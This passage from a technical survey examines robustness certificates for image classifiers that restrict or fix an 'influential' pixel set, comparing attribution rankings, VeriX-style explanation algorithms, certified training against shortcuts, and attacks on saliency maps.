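They estimated this distance with PGD, once for the top k pixels and once for all the others. They did this for different values of k and took the area under the resulting curve, averaged over 100 images. A low area for the top-ranked pixels means small changes to them are enough for an attack, while a high area for the rest means an attack that leaves the top-ranked pixels unchanged needs larger changes.

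| Ranking | MNIST, top-ranked | MNIST, the rest | ImageNet, top-ranked | ImageNet, the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 82.8 | 98.0 | 44.0 | 31.6 |
| Gradient | 91.7 | 88.0 | 45.5 | 27.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 92.0 | 86.0 | 46.3 | 26.0 |
| SHAP | 101.5 | 75.5 | 60.0 | 18.3 |
| Leave-one-out | 104.4 | 74.1 | 58.5 | 22.3 |
| Random | 193.8 | 64.4 | 56.1 | 18.0 |

Greedy-AS is the researchers' own method. SHAP estimates Shapley values, and leave-one-out replaces one feature at a time with zero.

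On digits, every ranking in the table clearly beats chance, and the gradient's value for the top-ranked pixels is less than half the random ranking's. Most of a digit image is background, so a random ranking includes many nearly useless pixels. On photographs, the gradient's advantage shrinks to 19%, and SHAP and leave-one-out do worse than random. Even a respected attribution method can therefore rank the wrong pixels first for this purpose. Hsieh and colleagues suspect that the plain gradient does well because, unlike leave-one-out, it needs no reference value.

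They measured the size of a change by its Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squared changes), not by the largest change to any pixel. This makes small sets of strong pixels look more influential by comparison. In the example with 1,000 pixels, flipping the decision takes a change of length 0.316 to the ten strong pixels or 0.318 to the 990 weak ones, so the two sets look about equally dangerous. Under a per-pixel budget, which limits the largest change to any pixel, the strong pixels need 0.1 and the weak ones only about 0.01. The results for "the rest" may therefore make the excluded pixels look safer than they are under the per-pixel budgets that certificates use.

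### Attacks outside the influential pixels

DeepCheck provides an unusually complete test of necessity because Gopinath and colleagues also tried all 784 pixels of each digit one at a time. Across the ten digits, they found 126 pixels that could each flip the decision alone, ranging from one in some images to 47 in the image of a 7. The following totals are calculated from their percentages for each digit.

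| Ranking | Found in top 5% | Found in top 10% | Found in top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 60 | 73 | 74 |
| Signed gradient | 22 | 33 | 62 |
| Size of the gradient | 18 | 31 | 72 |
| Expected by chance | 6 | 13 | 38 |

All three rankings do better than chance, but the best one leaves 66 of the 126 pixels outside its top 5%. Widening the selection from 10% to 30% adds only one of the 126. Gradient times input gives low ranks to dark pixels and to bright pixels that count against the predicted class, and an attacker may be able to use either kind.

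Ranking pixels by the size of the gradient can fail badly. In the image of a 3, only one pixel could flip the decision alone, and it ranked 254th by gradient size, though 21st by gradient times input. Testing each of the top 235 pixels by gradient size separately would have found no attack.

These counts are minimums, because DeepCheck searches only among changes that leave every ReLU in its original state. *Symbolic Execution for Importance Analysis and Adversarial Generation in Neural Networks*, a later paper on the tool by Gopinath, Zhang and colleagues, treats a failed search as proof that the network is robust to changes in the chosen pixels, but it is proof only for changes that don't switch any ReLU. The restriction should also help the gradient rankings, since the score is exactly linear in the region searched. The counts would exclude a decisive pixel whose gradient is zero until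 a ReLU switches, as in the earlier example.

In *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), who are not the ViTaX team, separated colour photographs into the foreground object and the background and attacked one part at a time. They attacked 500 CIFAR-10 images on each of three networks, letting the changed pixels take any colour. To find attacks, they used differential evolution, which repeatedly combines and improves a population of candidates using only the network's output.

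| Network | 1 pixel, foreground | 1 pixel, background | 3 pixels, foreground | 3 pixels, background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 11.8% | 6.2% | 40.2% | 19.4% |
| NiN | 19.2% | 9.8% | 59.8% | 35.6% |
| VGG-16 | 41.6% | 18.2% | 79.6% | 51.4% |

The background is safer than the foreground, but changing three background pixels was enough to fool VGG-16 on half the images. On ImageNet, changing a single background pixel flipped between 1% and 7% of decisions, depending on the network, compared with 3% to 11% for a foreground pixel. Some of the true rates must be higher, because the search evidently missed some attacks. Its success rate on VGG-16 fell to 48.2% with five background pixels instead of three, even though an attacker with five pixels can always leave two unchanged.

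Patches do more damage because they concentrate many changed pixels in one place. In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) put a 42-by-42 patch, about 2% of the image, near a corner of a 299-by-299 photograph, where it would be unlikely to cover the main object. In one experiment they optimised a separate patch for each image and position, and allowed values beyond the range of real pixels. Inception v3, a widely used photograph classifier, then misclassified the image in 98% of about 100 trials. Shifting one of these patches by a single pixel restored the original classification.

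Karmon and colleagues also trained patches to work across images and positions. They made one for each of 14 target classes and placed each one in the bottom right corner of 100 new photographs. With valid pixel values, the patches caused a misclassification in 79% of cases and produced the intended class in 74%. An attacker can therefore change the decision without touching the object, as long as the changes to the affected pixels can be large.

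It is less clear how attribution maps would have ranked those corners. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) studies printable patches that work anywhere in the camera's view and attributes their power to their extreme salience to the network. Karmon and colleagues tested that explanation by adjusting a patched image, step by step along the gradient, until the network returned to the original class. They then added up the size of the changes at each pixel. In some images the patch changed noticeably, though often no more than other areas, and in others it changed little. So a gradient map may not highlight a patch even after it has caused an error. A certificate uses a map of the unpatched image, which gives even less indication of where a patch could cause an error, but the experiment did not measure how the corners ranked in that map.

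Large changes to a few pixels are a different threat from small changes to many. *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification* (2019) reports an attack on Inception v3 that is closer to the usual budget because it limited the change to each pixel. The attack altered only pixels outside the box drawn around the object. The classifier gets the attacked photographs wrong, although they look almost identical to the originals. The demonstration shows that such attacks exist, but it covers too few images to show how common they are. The boxes were also imperfect.

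A classifier may rely on the background, so background pixels can have high attribution, and the foreground studies are indirect evidence about S. DeepCheck's exhaustive search is direct evidence, but it covers only ten digits and one small network. Together, these results make it unsafe to assume that excluded pixels are harmless, particularly if their values can change a lot.

### Looking for a worse set of the same size

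Greedy-AS shows that the top k pixels by gradient are not always the worst k. It builds S one pixel at a time, choosing the pixel expected to reduce ε*(S) most. To account for interactions between pixels, it adds random groups of the unchosen pixels to S, measures the smallest attack for each enlarged set, and fits a linear regression that estimates each pixel's average contribution. Two pixels that have little effect separately can then score well if they have a larger effect together.

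Greedy-AS's sets needed smaller changes to alter the decision than the gradient's sets did, by 10% on digits and 3% on photographs. On digits, Greedy-AS also picked black pixels that would complete another digit if they turned white. Since an attack only gives an upper bound on ε*(S), some of the gap could come from PGD working better on some sets than on others. The small gap on photographs is an encouraging sign that the gradient picks good sets, but Greedy-AS is a heuristic too, and neither method may have found a set that needs a much smaller change.

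Fel and colleagues prove that EVA's ranking, which uses verified scores, becomes optimal for ε*(S) once S contains every pixel involved in the nearest adversarial change, again assuming that this change is unique. The ranking is then optimal because S already permits the best attack on the whole image. The guarantee doesn't cover smaller sets. Under a per-pixel budget, S may have to be very large before the guarantee applies. If the margin is linear, for example, the nearest adversarial change moves every pixel whose slope isn't zero.

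Finding the worst set of k pixels exactly would require comparing an enormous number of sets, but one counterexample is enough to show that a given set S is not the worst. After obtaining a restricted certificate on S, a user can run PGD at the same budget on random sets of k pixels, the next k pixels in the ranking, and a set of k pixels built by Greedy-AS. If any attack succeeds, S is not the worst set of its size, and the certificate does not cover that attack. If they all fail, the case for the ranking is stronger but still not proven, because the search may have missed a successful attack.

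## What if the influential pixels are held fixed and the rest may change?

A complement certificate lets every pixel outside the influential set S vary and proves that these pixels are harmless as long as the pixels in S keep their original values. A successful attack on the pixels outside S proves that they matter, but a failed attack doesn't prove that they are harmless.

A certificate that holds the influential pixels fixed bounds the damage from changing the rest, whereas the restricted certificate bounds the damage from changing the influential pixels. Neither covers an attack that changes both groups at once, as the earlier four-pixel example showed.

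A complement certificate loses most of the computational saving. If S contains 20 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit, the restricted certificate lets those 20 change, while the complement certificate lets the other 764 change. Researchers who use complement certificates therefore rarely choose S in advance. They start with every pixel fixed and use a verifier to free as many as possible.

### Freeing pixels one at a time

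VeriX, the tool that Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VERIX*, describe, does this in a single pass:

1. Rank the pixels from least to most sensitive.
2. Take the next pixel and run the verifier with that pixel and all previously freed pixels varying within the budget.
3. If the verifier proves the decision robust, leave the pixel free. Otherwise, hold it fixed for the rest of the run.
4. Repeat until no pixels are left.

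The last successful proof covers all the freed pixels together, so the fixed pixels form a set S with a valid complement certificate. Wu and colleagues call this set an explanation. With a complete verifier, each fixed pixel also has a counterexample, an image that changes that pixel along with freed ones and flips the decision. In their nine-feature example, the verifier frees features 1 to 3, fixes 4 and 5, frees 6 and 7, fixes 8 and frees 9, which leaves {4, 5, 8} as the explanation.

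One pass over the pixels is enough because the set of free pixels only grows. If a counterexample shows that a pixel can't be freed, the same image would still be allowed if the pixel were freed later, so trying again would fail. The final set of fixed pixels is minimal, meaning that freeing any one of them would allow the decision to flip. But a different set with fewer pixels may also work.

In the four-pixel example, the margin was 2 + 1.0a + 0.6b + 0.4c + 0.3d. With a budget of 1.5 per pixel, changing a, b, c and d can lower it by up to 1.5, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.45 respectively.

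| Order of visits | Freed | Fixed | Worst margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| d, c, b, a | d, c, b | a | 0.05 |
| a, b, c, d | a, d | b, c | 0.05 |

Both fixed sets are minimal, but the second is twice as large. Visiting pixel a first uses three quarters of the margin, which leaves too little to free b or c. Guaranteeing the smallest set could require comparing exponentially many minimal sets, so VeriX relies on a good visiting order instead.

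The harm from a poor ranking is easier to see in VeriX than in ViTaX, where it can produce a misleadingly large certified set. In VeriX, a poor ranking frees damaging pixels early, which leaves a large fixed set.

### How much the order matters

VeriX ranks pixels by how far the predicted class's confidence falls when each is zeroed or, for MNIST, inverted. For the first ten MNIST test images, Wu and colleagues compared this order with 100 random orders per image. The sensitivity order almost always gave a smaller fixed set, often by a wide margin. They also report averages for larger samples:

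| Order | MNIST, ε = 5% | GTSRB, ε = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 180.6 pixels, 175 s | 357.0 pixels, 854 s |
| Random | 294.2 pixels, 157 s | 383.5 pixels, 814 s |

The ranking reduced the fixed set by 39% on digits but by only 7% on traffic signs. Later results suggest that the ranking itself caused much of the problem on signs. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban tried several pixel orders on a small GTSRB network with 20 ReLUs. With the same network, images and budget, VeriX's order left 737 pixels fixed on average and the bound-based order from VeriX+ left 357, so the older ranking made more than twice as many pixels seem necessary.

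They also tested an order based on the verified margin instead of the predicted class's score. As argued in an earlier section, the margin is the better quantity in principle, but it made little difference in these experiments. The margin-based order left 352 pixels fixed on the same GTSRB network. Its best improvement over the VeriX+ order was about 9%, and it did worse on one MNIST network.

Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAME* that all of these methods are circular, because choosing a good order requires knowing which pixels are important, and the search is supposed to find that out.

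### Why a digit's background belongs in the set

VeriX's fixed set for a handwritten 2 includes many of the white pixels that form the digit, as well as black pixels around it. Wu and colleagues explain that the network has to check that certain pixels on the left and in the middle are not white, because white strokes there could turn the 2 into a 0 or a 3. For an image of a 1, they used the counterexamples to show which fixed pixels rule out an 8, a 5 and a 2.

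This is direct evidence against selecting pixels by how bright or visible the object is, as gradient times input does on digits. A restricted certificate that excludes the background does not cover the strokes an attacker would most like to add.

The pattern of fixed pixels differs between networks. When VeriX ran on a convolutional network for traffic signs, the fixed pixels lay mostly inside the sign, and the surroundings were free to change. For the "road work" and "no passing" signs, the fixed pixels included the white area around the dark symbol.

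The location of the fixed pixels also depends on the order in which the method visits them. For a 30 mph sign and a fully connected network, VeriX fixed 276 pixels, many of them scattered around the background. VeriX+ fixed only 117, concentrated around the number. Fixing either set keeps the decision from changing, so a pixel's presence in one set doesn't show that the pixel is necessary.

### Testing many pixels at once

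VeriX runs the verifier once per pixel, even when many consecutive pixels in the ranking could be freed together. VeriX+ uses a form of binary search, first trying to free half of the pixels at once. If the proof succeeds, those pixels need no separate checks. If it fails, VeriX+ splits that half and tries again. It keeps the same pixel order, so with a complete verifier it finds the same final set as VeriX. VeriX+ also checks the rival classes from the highest-scoring down, because once the proof fails against one rival, the remaining checks are unnecessary.

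Wu and colleagues tested these changes on the first 100 images of each dataset, leaving out images that were robust even when every pixel could change. In the table, FC stands for a fully connected network and CNN for a convolutional one. The VeriX+ columns show results for binary search combined with the bound-based order.

| Network | VeriX pixels | VeriX time (s) | VeriX+ pixels | VeriX+ time (s) |
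|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FC | 186.7 | 92.3 | 179.5 | 28.4 |
| MNIST, CNN | 105.7 | 439.2 | 100.8 | 42.0 |
| GTSRB, FC | 529.4 | 614.9 | 333.6 | 149.7 |
| GTSRB, CNN | 569.0 | 1,897.6 | 355.8 | 251.0 |
| CIFAR-10, FC | 588.9 | 438.0 | 465.8 | 238.8 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN | 664.8 | 1,617.0 | 553.5 | 371.1 |

The time fell by 90% on the convolutional MNIST network, mostly because of binary search. The size of the sets fell by 37% on the convolutional GTSRB network, entirely because of the new order. The sets hardly shrank on MNIST, where Wu and colleagues suspect that the original sets were already close to the smallest possible.

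They also adapted QuickXplain, an older algorithm that tries to free the second half of a batch before splitting the first. This can produce smaller sets but takes longer. With VeriX's order, it reduced the average set size on the fully connected GTSRB network from 529 to 485 pixels. With the bound-based order, it barely reduced the average, which suggests that a good ranking already provides most of the benefit.

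Both algorithms test each batch jointly. Boumazouza and colleagues stress that freeing several pixels because each passed its own test would be unsound, since two pixels can be harmless separately but flip the decision together. Their method, FAME, can free a batch without visiting the pixels in a particular order. It computes a linear bound on the margin against each rival and the most that each pixel could lower that bound. It then looks for the largest group of pixels whose combined effect leaves every bound safe. With one rival, this means freeing the pixels with the smallest effects first. With several, a pixel can have a small effect against one rival and a large effect against another, so the choice becomes a knapsack problem with a separate limit on the total effect for each rival.

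The two-pixel network from the first section shows how loose bounds can keep pixels fixed unnecessarily. Its linear bound was 1.9 at the original image, and the pixels could lower it by 0.25 and 1.75, or 2.0 in total. A single round of FAME's calculation could therefore free either pixel but not both, even though the full certificate holds and so neither pixel needs to be fixed. FAME repeats the calculation on smaller regions to tighten the bounds. It can then run attacks and VeriX+ to measure how many unnecessary pixels remain. Boumazouza and colleagues report smaller sets and shorter times than VeriX+, and the first sets of this kind for a ResNet on CIFAR-10.

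### When a timeout makes a pixel look important

The deletion algorithm fixes a pixel whenever the proof fails, so with an incomplete verifier, some pixels end up in the set only because the bounds were too loose. When Wu and colleagues replaced VeriX's complete verifier with DeepPoly, the average fixed set on MNIST grew from 181 to 331 pixels. On GTSRB, where the budget was ten times smaller and the bounds tighter, it grew only from 357 to 385.

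A complete verifier with a time limit has the same problem. FaVeX, the method of De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, therefore sorts pixels into three groups instead of two:

- **Invariants** are pixels that the verifier has proved can all vary together without changing the decision.
- **Counterfactuals** are pixels for which the verifier found a counterexample.
- **Unknowns** are pixels for which it reached no conclusion.

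FaVeX also changes the test by leaving unknown pixels free in later checks instead of holding them fixed. The search for counterexamples can then change more pixels, but further proofs become much less likely. To prove a later pixel harmless, the verifier would also have to prove robustness for the smaller set of free pixels on which it has just failed.

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban illustrate the difference with the breast tumour classifier mentioned earlier. They visit its nine features in numerical order, first with the standard algorithm and then with FaVeX's three groups.

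| Feature | Standard algorithm | Three groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | proved harmless | proved harmless |
| 6 | counterexample, fixed | counterexample |
| 7 | timeout, fixed | unknown, stays free |
| 8 | proved harmless | counterexample |
| 9 | timeout, fixed | counterexample |

The standard algorithm returns {6, 7, 9} without distinguishing feature 6, which can flip the decision, from features 7 and 9, whose checks timed out. The second run's counterexample for feature 8 shows that feature 7 cannot be freed from the standard set, but feature 9 is still undecided.

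The new grouping has a weakness, which feature 8 illustrates. Feature 8 is harmless while feature 7 is fixed but counts as a counterfactual once feature 7 is free. A counterexample in FaVeX can involve the unknown pixels as well as the one under test, so it doesn't prove that the tested pixel has to stay fixed. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban consider the counterfactuals the more informative part of the explanation. Counterfactuals are better supported than timeouts, but whether a pixel gets that label still depends on which other pixels the verifier failed to resolve.

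On larger networks, every pixel in the standard algorithm's answers was unresolved. The researchers tested two convolutional networks trained for provable robustness: CNN-3, with about 25,000 ReLUs, and CNN-7, with about 230,000. They allowed up to 60 seconds per check and averaged the results over ten images for CNN-3 and only three for CNN-7.

| Network and budget | Method | Counterexample found | Unresolved | Time (s) |
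|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-3, MNIST, 0.25 | Standard | 0 | 247.8 | 2,690 |
| | Three groups | 160.3 | 94.4 | 613 |
| CNN-7, MNIST, 0.25 | Standard | 0 | 452.0 | 14,318 |
| | Three groups | 207.3 | 249.3 | 4,447 |
| CNN-7, CIFAR-10, 16/255 | Standard | 0 | 730.7 | 25,487 |
| | Three groups | 467.0 | 266.3 | 6,533 |

After seven hours per CIFAR-10 image, the standard algorithm had fixed 731 pixels without finding a counterexample for any of them. The three-group version fixed about the same number in under two hours and found counterexamples for most of them.

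FaVeX saves time in three ways. It stops using binary search once a check on a single pixel fails, because long runs of harmless pixels are rare after that. It reuses the ReLU splits from the previous proof. And it starts each attack from the most promising image found so far, changing only the newly freed pixels. On small networks, the three changes together were up to 16 times as fast as binary search alone. On the 20-ReLU GTSRB network, the average time fell from 345 to 26 seconds while the fixed set stayed at 352 pixels.

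On CNN-7, binary search was slower than checking pixels one by one, and reusing splits barely helped. But the new attack raised the average number of counterfactuals on MNIST from 151 to 196, with a corresponding fall in unknowns. The classifier was the same, so about 45 pixels changed group because the search was better.

### Do decisions rest on a few pixels?

In the measured cases, the verifier had to hold many more pixels fixed than it would if the classifier used only a handful. On MNIST, the average number of fixed pixels ranges from 71 for FaVeX's smallest network to 457 for CNN-7, or 9% to 58% of the image. On CIFAR-10, VeriX+ had to fix 45% of the pixels for one network and 54% for the other, although each remaining pixel could change by only 1%.

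These sizes matter for top-k selection. The deletion algorithm visits the lowest-ranked pixels first. If holding the 20 highest-ranked pixels fixed were enough to protect a digit, the algorithm, with a complete verifier, would free the other 764 and return at most 20. If it returns 180 instead, changes outside the top 20 can flip the decision, and the same is true for the top 50 or the top 100. A certificate that covers only changes to those top pixels would miss changes to other pixels that are known to flip the decision.

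This conclusion depends on real counterexamples, so it doesn't follow for a set of pixels that were fixed because of timeouts. It also doesn't apply to images that are robust with all pixels free, since nothing has to be fixed, and the VeriX+ averages leave these images out. Such images are rare for ordinary networks but can be common after robust training. Among correctly classified digits, adversarial training raised their share from 4% to 52% at a budget of 5%. For the remaining digits, it reduced the average fixed set from 177 to 128 pixels.

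A large fixed set also does not mean that each pixel in it is important. If 100 identical pixels can each lower a margin of 1 by 0.02, the verifier can free 49 of them and has to fix the other 51. Any 51 would do, and which ones it fixes depends on the order in which it visits them. The decision here depends on many small contributions, which is when a short list of influential pixels is least useful.

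Other research seems to support the hope that a few pixels are enough. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, looked for the smallest set of pixels that a photograph classifier needs to give its original answer. Their tool, ReX, blanks out the image and restores pixels in order of estimated importance until the original class returns. The average set ranged from 5% to 25% of the image across 15 ImageNet models. Large modern networks tended to need the fewest pixels.

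ReX sets all the other pixels to one baseline value, so it shows only that the decision stays the same under that replacement. A complement certificate covers every combination of values within the budget. Neither result implies the other, because the baseline usually lies far outside the budget. Kelly and colleagues also note that an image can contain several sufficient sets of pixels. In one photograph of a seashell, the pixels that were enough for a ResNet did not overlap with those another model needed.

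A set of pixels chosen without a proof can fail to preserve the classifier's decision when the rest of the image changes in more than one way. Wu and colleagues tested Anchors, which selects image segments that should be enough to preserve the decision. They kept the selected pixels and filled in the rest from other images in the dataset. On MNIST, Anchors kept 495 pixels on average, yet only 37 of 100 decisions survived all 1,000 replacements tried on each image. On GTSRB, only 15 of 100 did. VeriX guarantees 100%, but for much smaller changes than these replacements, so the comparison is uneven. ViTaX's freezing test uses the same kind of replacement, so it is also limited as evidence about small perturbation budgets.

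### Training a network to ignore marked pixels

Developers can train a network to ignore pixels that should not matter, instead of measuring which pixels it ignores. People or an automatic procedure must first mark the irrelevant pixels in the training images. In ISIC, a collection of skin photographs, half of the non-cancerous images contain a coloured patch, and a network can learn to rely on the patch instead of the skin. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

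*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) builds a complement certificate into training. Its method, IBP-Ex, gives each marked pixel an interval around its original value, holds the other pixels fixed, and pushes the intervals through the network. It computes a loss from the lowest possible score of the correct class and the highest possible scores of the other classes, and adds this to the ordinary loss. The added term penalises the network whenever changes to the marked pixels might alter the decision.

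The main measure is worst-group accuracy. The researchers divide the test images into groups, such as non-cancerous images without a patch, and report the lowest group accuracy. A network that relies on a shortcut can have good average accuracy and still fail badly on images where the shortcut is missing.

On ISIC, IBP-Ex raised this figure from 55.9% to 64.2%. On photographs of plant leaves, where the marked region is the background, it rose from 54.8% to 73.8%. On Decoy-MNIST, which places a misleading colour panel next to each digit, the method reached only 47.6%. Heo and colleagues attribute this to the size of the marked region, which is half the image. Adding a penalty on the gradient at the marked pixels raised the result to 95.0%.

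A gradient penalty is a weak protection by itself because it acts only at the training image. As in the flat-gradient example, the output can be flat there and change steeply nearby. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, therefore penalise the largest gradient anywhere in the marked region's box:

penalty = λ · max over ξ of ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖, with ‖ξ‖ ≤ ε.

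Here m is 1 for marked pixels and 0 for the rest, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The R4 family of methods includes three ways to estimate the maximum. Rand-R4 samples random changes, Adv-R4 uses an attack to search for the worst one, and Cert-R4 computes a guaranteed upper bound with interval arithmetic. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. Decoy-DERM adds an artificial shortcut to medical images of skin.

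| Training | Decoy-MNIST | Decoy-DERM | ISIC | Plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.4 | 48.4 | 51.7 | 52.5 |
| IBP-Ex | 83.7 | 67.5 | 69.6 | 72.4 |
| IBP-Ex with gradient penalty | 88.1 | 70.1 | 70.9 | 76.0 |
| Rand-R4 | 88.9 | 69.5 | 78.2 | 66.5 |
| Adv-R4 | 89.5 | 70.5 | 66.7 | 79.2 |
| Cert-R4 | 94.7 | 78.1 | 71.5 | 82.3 |

Cert-R4 is best on three of the four datasets. Some gaps are uncertain, since its ISIC result has a standard deviation of 9 points. The baselines differ from those of Heo and colleagues, so results can be compared only within each study.

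Worst-group accuracy counts correct answers, whether or not they are proven robust. Ghitu and colleagues come closer to certification by measuring the gap between guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the marked pixels' gradients. On Decoy-MNIST, the average gap fell from about 500 with ordinary training to 0.93 with Cert-R4. The Cert-R4 gap was only 2.4% of the gap for the unmarked pixels, so the network had not simply become insensitive to every pixel. The plain gradient penalty did have that effect on ISIC, where it produced the smallest gap for the marked pixels but a worst-group accuracy of only 63%.

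A small gap during training doesn't certify the decision on a new image. To certify it, a user has to mark the new image's irrelevant pixels and run a verifier that lets those pixels vary. Training makes the proof more likely to succeed, but its reliance on interval arithmetic limits it to fairly small networks. Heo and colleagues recommend IBP-Ex only for networks with fewer than four layers. Ghitu and colleagues report ImageNet results for Rand-R4 and Adv-R4 but not for Cert-R4.

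## Does the selection survive when the image or the model changes?

A restricted certificate is a proof about a fixed set of pixels S, but S comes from an attribution map, which depends on both the image and the network's weights. A fragile map does far more harm when it is computed from an image that an attacker may already have changed than from one known to be clean.

### Auditing clean images and certifying incoming ones

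In an offline audit, a developer computes S once from a clean test image x and runs the verifier on that image. The certificate on S is valid even if a slightly different image would have produced a very different map.

A deployed system may receive an altered image x̃ instead of the clean image x. It computes a new influential set S̃ from x̃ and certifies the decision around x̃. The user wants to know whether the network would give x the same class. The certificate guarantees this only if x lies in the box around x̃, which requires every altered pixel to be in S̃ and no alteration to exceed ε. A full certificate around x̃ needs only the second condition, because its box lets every pixel vary.

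A two-pixel example shows what can go wrong. Let a and b be changes to the pixels, and suppose that

margin = 1 + 0.5a − 4·max(0, b − 0.4) + 4·max(0, b − 0.8).

On the clean image, a and b are 0 and the margin is 1. Raising b from 0.4 to 0.8 lowers the margin by 1.6, but changing b outside that range has no effect on it. An attacker sets b to 1, which brings the margin to −0.6, so the network predicts the rival. The margin's gradient there is 0.5 for a and 0 for b, the same as on the clean image, so with k = 1 the system still selects a.

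The verifier then lets a vary by up to 1 while b stays at its altered value. The margin ranges from −1.1 to −0.1, so the rival class scores higher everywhere in the box, and the system gets a valid certificate for the wrong class. If S̃ had contained b, the box would have included the clean image, and the proof would have failed.

The map in this example didn't change at all, so a stable map is not enough to protect a deployed system. Stability helps if the attacker alters pixels in the clean image's influential set, because those pixels stay selected, but any other pixels the attacker alters stay out of S̃.

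In *EnsembleSHAP*, Wang and Jia (2026) distinguish two kinds of attack on attribution maps. A prediction-preserving attack changes the map but not the predicted class. An explanation-preserving attack, as in the example, changes the class while keeping the map the same. They point out that theoretical work on robust attribution has mostly dealt with the first kind, although the second is the one that can hide altered pixels from a deployed system.

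### Attacks on the map

Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues published a well-known prediction-preserving attack in 2019, which Gu, Weng and colleagues (2023) describe in *Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping*. The attack finds the k highest-ranked pixels on the clean map, then uses PGD to lower their total score. A ReLU network's gradient is constant between the points where a ReLU switches on or off, so it gives the attack no direction to follow. The attack therefore uses a copy of the network with a smooth function in place of each ReLU.

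The usual measure of damage is the top-K overlap, the number of pixels that rank in the top K both before and after the attack. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) points out that the numerical distance between two maps is a poor substitute. If three pixels score 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, raising the first to 2.0 changes the map by 1.0 without changing the order, while raising the second to 1.1 changes it by only 0.2 but puts a different pixel on top.

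In *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) ran a version of this attack on MNIST and measured how many of the pixels in the top quarter of the map stayed there. On an ordinary network, 57.3% did, compared with the 25% expected by chance for two unrelated rankings. On a network trained to resist adversarial examples, the overlap was 58.5%, so making the decision harder to change barely protected the selection. Training aimed at the map itself kept the overlap above 80%, but provided no proof of robustness.

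*Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (2018) gives early evidence that attacks on photographs can also preserve the explanation. It describes a patch, placed in a corner of the image, that makes the network predict a chosen wrong class. The patch's training objective included a penalty for Grad-CAM highlighting its location, so the patch could change the prediction without standing out on the map. Selecting the top pixels of such a map would leave out the pixels that caused the error.

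### Maps that barely depend on the weights

Retraining a network invalidates its old certificates, because each proof applies to one set of weights. The developer has to run the verifier again and should also recompute S. Recomputing S is pointless if the attribution method produces nearly the same map regardless of what the network has learned.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a test of whether a saliency map depends on the model's weights. For a linear function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights must change the gradient map. The test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, whether all at once, cumulatively, layer by layer, or in a single layer at a time, and compares the new maps with the originals. A second test compares maps from a network trained on the true labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels.

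In the first results, only two of the original methods fully passed both tests, according to the review *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023). For an image of a handwritten 0, most methods gave very similar maps for the properly trained network and the one trained on random labels. Another review, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), lists guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM among the methods that failed.

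Later work made this verdict less clear. When an image shows only a digit on an empty background, a map has little else to highlight, so similar maps may reflect the task rather than a fault in the method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes an experiment in which each image contains a digit and a shape, and one network is trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. The maps highlighted whichever object determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version of the test.

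The original randomisation test is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the maps of a new image classifier changed greatly when its weights were randomised. Passing this test is a reasonable minimum requirement for a method that selects pixels, but it shows only that the weights affect the map.

### Proving that the top of the map stays in place

Levine and colleagues also developed a certificate for the selection itself. They start from SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, but they convert each map to 0s and 1s before averaging. A pixel gets 1 if it is among the highest-scoring pixels in that copy and 0 otherwise. Its final score, h, is the share of copies in which it gets 1.

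Averaging over noise limits how quickly the shares can change. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the alteration has Euclidean length at most ρ, a pixel with share h is guaranteed to stay at or above every pixel whose share is no more than

L(h) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(h) − 2ρ/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The factor of 2 is there because one pixel's share may fall while the other's rises.

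To certify that at least i of the top K pixels stay in the top K, the method checks that L of the i-th largest share is at least the (2K − i)-th largest share. For K = 10 and i = 8, this means comparing the 8th and 12th pixels. If the check succeeds, the top eight stay ahead of every pixel originally ranked 12th or lower. If all eight remain in the top ten, the guarantee holds. If one of them drops out, the pixels that finish ahead of it must come from the original top 11, so at least nine of the original ten remain. When ρ is a tenth of σ and the 8th pixel has 80% of the votes, the check succeeds only if the 12th has at most 73.9%.

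These figures assume that the shares are known exactly. With a finite number of copies, the method must allow for sampling error, which is large for photographs because the guarantee must hold for all 150,528 colour values at once. With SmoothGrad's usual 50 copies, the error allowance alone requires a gap of 79 percentage points between the two shares. Levine and colleagues therefore used 8,192 copies, which reduces the allowance for each share to about 3 points.

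Even then, averaging the gradient sizes directly gave useless guarantees on ImageNet, while the voting version gave meaningful ones. But Levine and colleagues allowed only tiny alterations. They set ρ to 0.03, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, which is enough to change about 58 colour values by one grey level each.

Gu and colleagues' tool, CORGI, works on class activation mapping (CAM), a forerunner of Grad-CAM that combines the last convolutional layer's feature maps using the network's own output weights. Instead of sampling images, CORGI computes lower and upper bounds on each cell of the map that provably hold for every image in the allowed box. If the smallest lower bound among the top k cells is at least the largest upper bound among the others, no allowed change can alter the selection. A binary search finds the largest perturbation budget for which this holds.

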